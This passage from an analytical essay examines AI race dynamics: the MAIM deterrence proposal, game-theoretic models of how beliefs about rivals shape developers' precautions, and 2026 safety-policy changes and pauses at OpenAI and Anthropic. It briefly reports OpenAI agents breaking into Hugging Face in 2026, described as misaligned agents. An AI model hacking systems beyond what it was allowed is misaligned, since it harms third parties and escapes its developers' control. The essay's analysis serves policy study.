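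The main red line in "Superintelligence Strategy" is a "recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no people doing the research. The paper also recommends that governments discuss their red lines, agree on ways to verify what data centres are doing, and build those data centres away from cities. The name of its proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", recalls mutually assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state following this proposal would act before its rival finished its project.

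The proposal depends on what each side thinks the other believes. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, a government will hold back only if it expects an attack on its project. It will expect one mainly if it thinks its rival regards advanced AI as decisive or extremely dangerous. The rival must also believe that it can recognise the forbidden project and stop it without consequences it considers unacceptable. If American leaders regarded their country's data centres as commercial property while Chinese leaders regarded them as the start of a bid for domination, the Americans could cross a Chinese red line without knowing it, as they did in Korea in 1950.

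Critics doubt that governments could define the line or tell when a rival had crossed it. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, whereas AI development has no single moment like the launch of a missile. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, a research institute deeply worried about superintelligence, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence and finds that it falls short. It argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react.

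Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections allow months or years. They add that deterrence often works without exact red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the American power grid alone, which weakens the example.

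RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman raised a different objection. A government that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100, stopping is worth 0 and being sabotaged is worth minus 5. Going ahead is then the better choice if the project has even a 5 percent chance of escaping sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still help by forcing a determined rival to spend heavily on protection and by steering it away from the riskiest methods. They also expect few governments to continue once they anticipate further escalation. If so, fear of war deters them rather than fear of sabotage, and the proposal is a kind of brinkmanship.

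Arnold describes a scenario in which the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakes this for a superintelligence project and sabotages it, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. The American government might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms because it involved no unusual data centre. Each side would also have reasons to hide its progress, and spying to monitor a rival's work looks much like spying to copy it.

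Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could cause premature attacks, but say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They are partly right, since frightened governments might sabotage each other even if they had never heard of the proposal. But preparing for sabotage and making it more acceptable could also make governments quicker to act on a bad estimate. Shared inspections would reduce that danger, so the proposal looks much safer with the verification measures.

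Two of their replies are also in some tension. They say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. Untraceable sabotage is a poor signal, because the victim might blame a technical fault or a third country.

Other proposals try to reduce the fear itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses on resilience, so that the United States could withstand a rival's advances without winning the race or slowing it down. A country confident that it could survive in second place would have less reason to attack the leader.

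The leader could also try to prove that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that signals it would not use decisive power against its rival's sovereignty, which reverses Fearon's usual problem of a defender signalling that it would fight. The rival must choose whether to attack before the leader gains that power. It has difficulty trusting the signal because an aggressive leader would want to send the same one.

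### Would an AI race make war more likely?

Most recent work on this subject relies on arguments and models rather than data. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race could make both sides more confident of victory, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft or missiles. They add that a race could lead governments to fear a disarming strike and react too quickly in a crisis, and could make a clash over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips, more dangerous. But they also give reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless would be an extraordinary step. The first reason may be weakening, since the United States mentioned "super intelligence" when it announced its incident channel with China.

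Experts disagree about whether faster AI progress would increase the danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, which suggests that faster progress could be stabilising. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that unchecked competition risks disaster.

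Formal models make it easier to see which assumptions drive such conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Leaving aside the upfront cost of acting, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile in this model only if victory is worth more than

(1 − π) × D / π,

where D is the damage from nuclear war and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If D is 1,000, victory must be worth 1,000 when π is 50 percent and 9,000 when it is 10 percent. Greater potential damage therefore makes a strike less attractive. In the model's AGI race, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, because a player who waits does nothing to reduce its likelihood.

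Whether a government should race to build a dangerous system depends partly on how likely its rival is to build it anyway. Suppose a hurried project by either side has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000, and getting there first is worth 30. Racing is then worth 30 − 100, or −70. Waiting is worth −100 if the rival is certain to build the system, but only −40 if the chance is 40 percent. The government should race only if it puts that chance above 70 percent, so overestimating the rival's determination could change its decision.

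Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think governments can influence that chance. In their revised payoffs, each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a lone racer gets 3 and its rival 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but much of their case clearly depends on the claim that one side's restraint encourages the other's.

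Other models of an AI race either depend on the rivals' perceptions or leave them out. In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the decision to race depends on how the perceived benefit of being first compares with the perceived risk. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, but that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when a moratorium would suit both sides. It leaves out their uncertainty about who is ahead, but suggests that more uncertainty could make a moratorium easier to sustain. If so, better estimates of a rival's progress would not always make the world safer.

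Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use more historical material in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They judge that smaller wars are likely to raise the risk of war between great powers as AI advances, partly because armies can use these wars to test AI weapons, which speeds up an arms race. They do not estimate the size of this effect or the overall risk of a great-power war.

No state is known to have attacked another to stop it from developing advanced AI, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Since the United States and China both do, this record is somewhat reassuring about missile strikes between them, but less so about covert sabotage, which carries a lower risk of retaliation.

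American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would transform the balance of power in Asia, and his officials explored acting with the Soviet Union to stop China from building one. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations with Mao Zedong's government.

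## How AI developers respond to what they believe about rivals

A government that overestimates a rival's technology may build hundreds of missiles it does not need, while an AI developer that makes the same mistake is more likely to bring forward a release, buy more computing power or shorten its safety tests. Developers cannot see inside each other's laboratories, so they have to interpret visible actions, and alarming ones often have innocent explanations.

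A company may release a model early because it cut its testing short, because the tests went well, because a customer was waiting, or because the model was too weak to need the strictest checks. A late release is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but a competitor that noticed only the delay might have thought that OpenAI had stopped making progress.

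A large computing contract could be for training a much stronger model, serving existing customers, or fixing a price before chips become scarcer. Even the seller may not know the buyer's purpose. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer for data-centre capacity from Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company.

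Dropping a safety commitment can look more aggressive than it is. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. A rival could have taken this as a sign that Anthropic was about to speed up development. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

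### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a developer's position in a race affects its caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

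Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

This is the safest the leader can be without tempting the second team to overtake it. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so trying to win would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is better than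 the 0.25 it would get by losing.

With an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the team believed its lead was only 0.2, it would choose a safety level of 0.2 and accept an 80 percent chance of disaster. The 80 percent figure comes from extending the formula of Armstrong and colleagues to a case they do not study. The teams in their model cannot make this mistake, because they either know a capability exactly or know only the range it could fall in.

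A leader that overestimates its lead can either lower or raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the lead is really 0.2, but the leader believes it is 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. A rival that notices the mistake can win with a safety level of just under 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster about 60 percent, instead of the 80 percent it would be if the leader had judged its lead correctly. A rival that does not notice would expect the leader to choose 0.2 and would take no precautions in order to keep up. It would then win, and disaster would be certain.

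Misjudging a rival's hostility can be as harmful as misjudging its progress. With a lead of 0.3 and a rival enmity of 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety. If it wrongly thinks the rival's enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. This is another form of Jervis's spiral, in which the leader endangers both sides by overestimating how much its rival wants to beat it.

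The model is useful mainly for showing which beliefs matter. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it leaves out customers, regulators and second chances, and assumes that a given reduction in safety always produces the same gain in speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and considers a promise to share very large profits. If rivals believed such a promise, they would mind losing less, which corresponds to lower enmity in the model.

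*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of development steps. Players who ignore safety move faster and avoid its costs, but take on a risk that affects only them. The model treats races that will end soon separately from those with many steps left. A developer's belief about how soon the race will end could therefore matter, as well as its belief about who is ahead.

### When more information helps

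It might seem that developers would be safer if they knew exactly how far their rivals had got. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can increase the danger. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows them all. In the model, capabilities fall at random between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

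| Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When both capabilities are known, even two very strong teams will take risks with safety if they are close in capability. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the third row, sharing information makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 1 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

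In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its races between two states vary in *decisiveness*, which is how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.2 once its precautions are accounted for wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6, and 98 percent when it is 20.

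In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but drastically reduce safety if they discover they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, the two effects balance at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own.

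The paper illustrates its theory with four historical cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. The launch of Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States began to race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. In the missile gap, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers do not try to catch up. With only one case for each combination, these examples hardly test the theory. South Africa's neighbours might also have been unable to start a nuclear race even if they had known about its weapons.

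Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter. Each side then spends less on safety, because it pays for all of its own precautions but shares the benefit. This version fits AI companies better than one in which only the winner can cause harm, because a developer can cause an accident without winning the race or even releasing a model. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on an unreleased model.

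The effect of AI companies sharing information about their progress depends partly on whether they think a small lead would decide the race. If they think several companies can prosper together, showing how far each has got should reduce the danger. But if they believe that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that the first company to reach that point wins everything, the same information could make two close rivals more reckless.

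Researchers could test whether people or AI agents behave as these models predict by giving every team the same payoffs, telling some that their lead is 0.6 and others that it is 0.2, and seeing which take more precautions. Two of the war games described earlier offer partial evidence. In the crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023, what players knew about a rival's AI had no observable effect on their strategy, but the players were leading governments and had no product to release. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when a deadline meant that the side ahead on the last turn would win. This is consistent with the claim that decisive races are more dangerous, although GPT-5.2 was choosing military actions rather than safety levels.

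### Alarms and safety policies

Companies react to rivals' releases. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's managers declared a "code red" and reassigned staff to AI products. Three years later, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also declared a code red and delayed advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT. In both cases the rival had made real progress and anybody could try its product, so the alarms are poor evidence that the companies misperceived their rivals. The companies may also have feared losing users, and neither alarm is evidence that the company cut its safety testing.

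Written safety policies are better evidence of how beliefs about rivals could affect precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of capability. Its section on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to lower these requirements if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

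OpenAI judges for itself whether these conditions hold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, partly from public evidence about other companies' safeguards, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The clause requires OpenAI to share information that supports its claim to be more protective than the rival, but no one outside the company has to agree beforehand.

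OpenAI published this version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk.

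The conditions in the clause make a hasty reaction less likely, but an error could still spread if several companies had similar clauses. Suppose one company's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and its rival's score 80, but the first company believes the rival's score is 50. If it also judged the added risk to be small, it could lower its own score to 51. The rival, correctly seeing a score of 51, could then go down to 52. Each company would have stayed above the score it believed the other had, and neither could go lower without another mistake, but the first error would have lowered their combined score by 67 points.

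Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It promises to stay in line with them only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic itself judges whether that condition is met, though it also aims to have outside experts review its risk reports.

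Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected other companies to do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, requires proof that a rival has already acted.

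Other explanations from Anthropic put more weight on competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But the change was less abrupt than it looked, because, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee's personal account on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

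Beliefs about rivals can also strengthen safeguards. GovAI reports that Anthropic has promised to match competitors' safety measures if they work better than its own and cost about the same. Even mistaken beliefs could help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. If so, rivals would be adopting it because they overestimated how much it helped with recruitment.

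### Restraint or tactics in 2026

In 2026 several developers took or proposed steps that rivals could have read either as restraint or as a bid for advantage. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

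The letter describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is an argument about incentives, since a company could feel that pressure even if it knew everything about its rivals. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. If people at each company wanted to slow down but thought their rivals did not, the signatures would have corrected that false belief.

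In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Pachocki on the urgency of improving safety practices and preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". The company thus slowed its own work while expecting others to reach similar capabilities.

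In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He urged other companies to act as if the attack had happened to them. His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

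Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman differed from Amodei on one point, saying that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

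People outside the companies were more suspicious. The Indian Express reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, questioned Amodei's motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would protect established companies from newcomers. It also argues that the evaluators may not be independent, since Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

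In public, rival executives treated the proposal as restraint, while critics and governments were more likely to see it as a tactic. The executives' statements are weak evidence of their private beliefs, because it is easy to agree with a call for safety. Musk also earns money from Anthropic's growth. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is better evidence, since keeping it would expose OpenAI to outside scrutiny. If he had thought the plan was merely a trick to preserve Anthropic's lead, he would have had good reason to resist it. But he might also have copied the promise to keep OpenAI from looking less careful than Anthropic.

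OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders cannot check how much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic said that its decision was unrelated to any security incident, and OpenAI attributed its pause to safety and security work. If these explanations are accurate, neither company slowed down in response to the other.

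Rivals could have interpreted OpenAI's pause in several ways. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. A competitor might therefore have taken the pause as a sign that OpenAI felt comfortably ahead, and sped up to catch it. It might also have suspected technical trouble, or concluded that it could slow down too without falling further behind. Rivals cannot tell from the length of a pause which interpretation is right.

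Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Without that knowledge, the "marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's framework is hard to use, because the company would first have to confirm that a rival's safeguards were weaker. A developer can therefore easily misjudge a rival's caution as well as its progress.

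To help create a common measure of progress, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. InfoCom reports that the scores come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and that Pachocki acknowledges they are hard to compare between companies and miss some gains from step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that even a perfect measure of capability could make a close and decisive race more dangerous. Evidence from evaluators inside the companies would show each rival's precautions as well as its capability, so companies could agree to be more careful and check that the others were keeping their word.

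### Fear of a rival or fear of losing money

A company may hurry a release because it overestimates a rival, or because it judges the rival correctly and wants the customers. The earlier formula for a leader's choice helps to separate these explanations. Suppose that hurrying gains a company 10 if its nearest rival is far behind, and 30 if the rival is about to release a similar model and take its customers. A disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. The company should hurry only if it puts the chance of causing a disaster below about 1 percent in the first case and 2.9 percent in the second.

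| Chance that hurrying causes a disaster, as the company sees it | If it thinks the rival is far behind | If it thinks the rival is close |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Hurry | Hurry |
| 2% | Wait | Hurry |
| 5% | Wait | Wait |

A mistake about the rival can change the decision only in the middle row. In the top row, the commercial incentive is enough to explain the early release, even if an executive blames the rival. In the bottom row, the company waits even if it greatly overestimates the rival.

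AI companies' clearest changes of plan in 2026 mostly followed new beliefs about their own models, not about their rivals. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face and after it found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. This is a move from a higher row of the table to a lower one. If the pauses were as costly as OpenAI says, a simple wish to sell more does not explain them. But an AI company has commercial reasons to avoid another scandal, so the pauses do not show that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit.

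Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment depended more on its rivals. The company predicted that others might continue without strong safeguards, but a company that did not expect this could have made the same change to avoid losing business. To distinguish these motives, researchers would need to know whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment if it had expected its rivals to be careful. Its promise to follow stricter standards if others do suggests that it might have, but how it acts if they adopt those standards would be better evidence.

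AI developers can race even when they judge their rivals correctly. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the players cannot prevent a catastrophe by waiting. If AI companies are in the same position, correcting their beliefs about each other will not slow them down, and only a change in incentives, such as a rule that binds them all, would help. But waiting may help if racing makes opponents more likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. Amodei concedes something similar when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Zvi thinks Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence has drawn others into the race.

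The two explanations can also become hard to separate over time. If a company speeds up because it wrongly believes a rival is sprinting, the rival may start sprinting too, which would make the belief true. Researchers who looked only at the later stage would see two well-informed companies responding to real competition. To find the original mistake, they would need records from before the first company sped up, such as its release schedule, its estimate of the rival's progress and the tests it had planned. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could preserve these records and compare them with what the rival was doing at the time.
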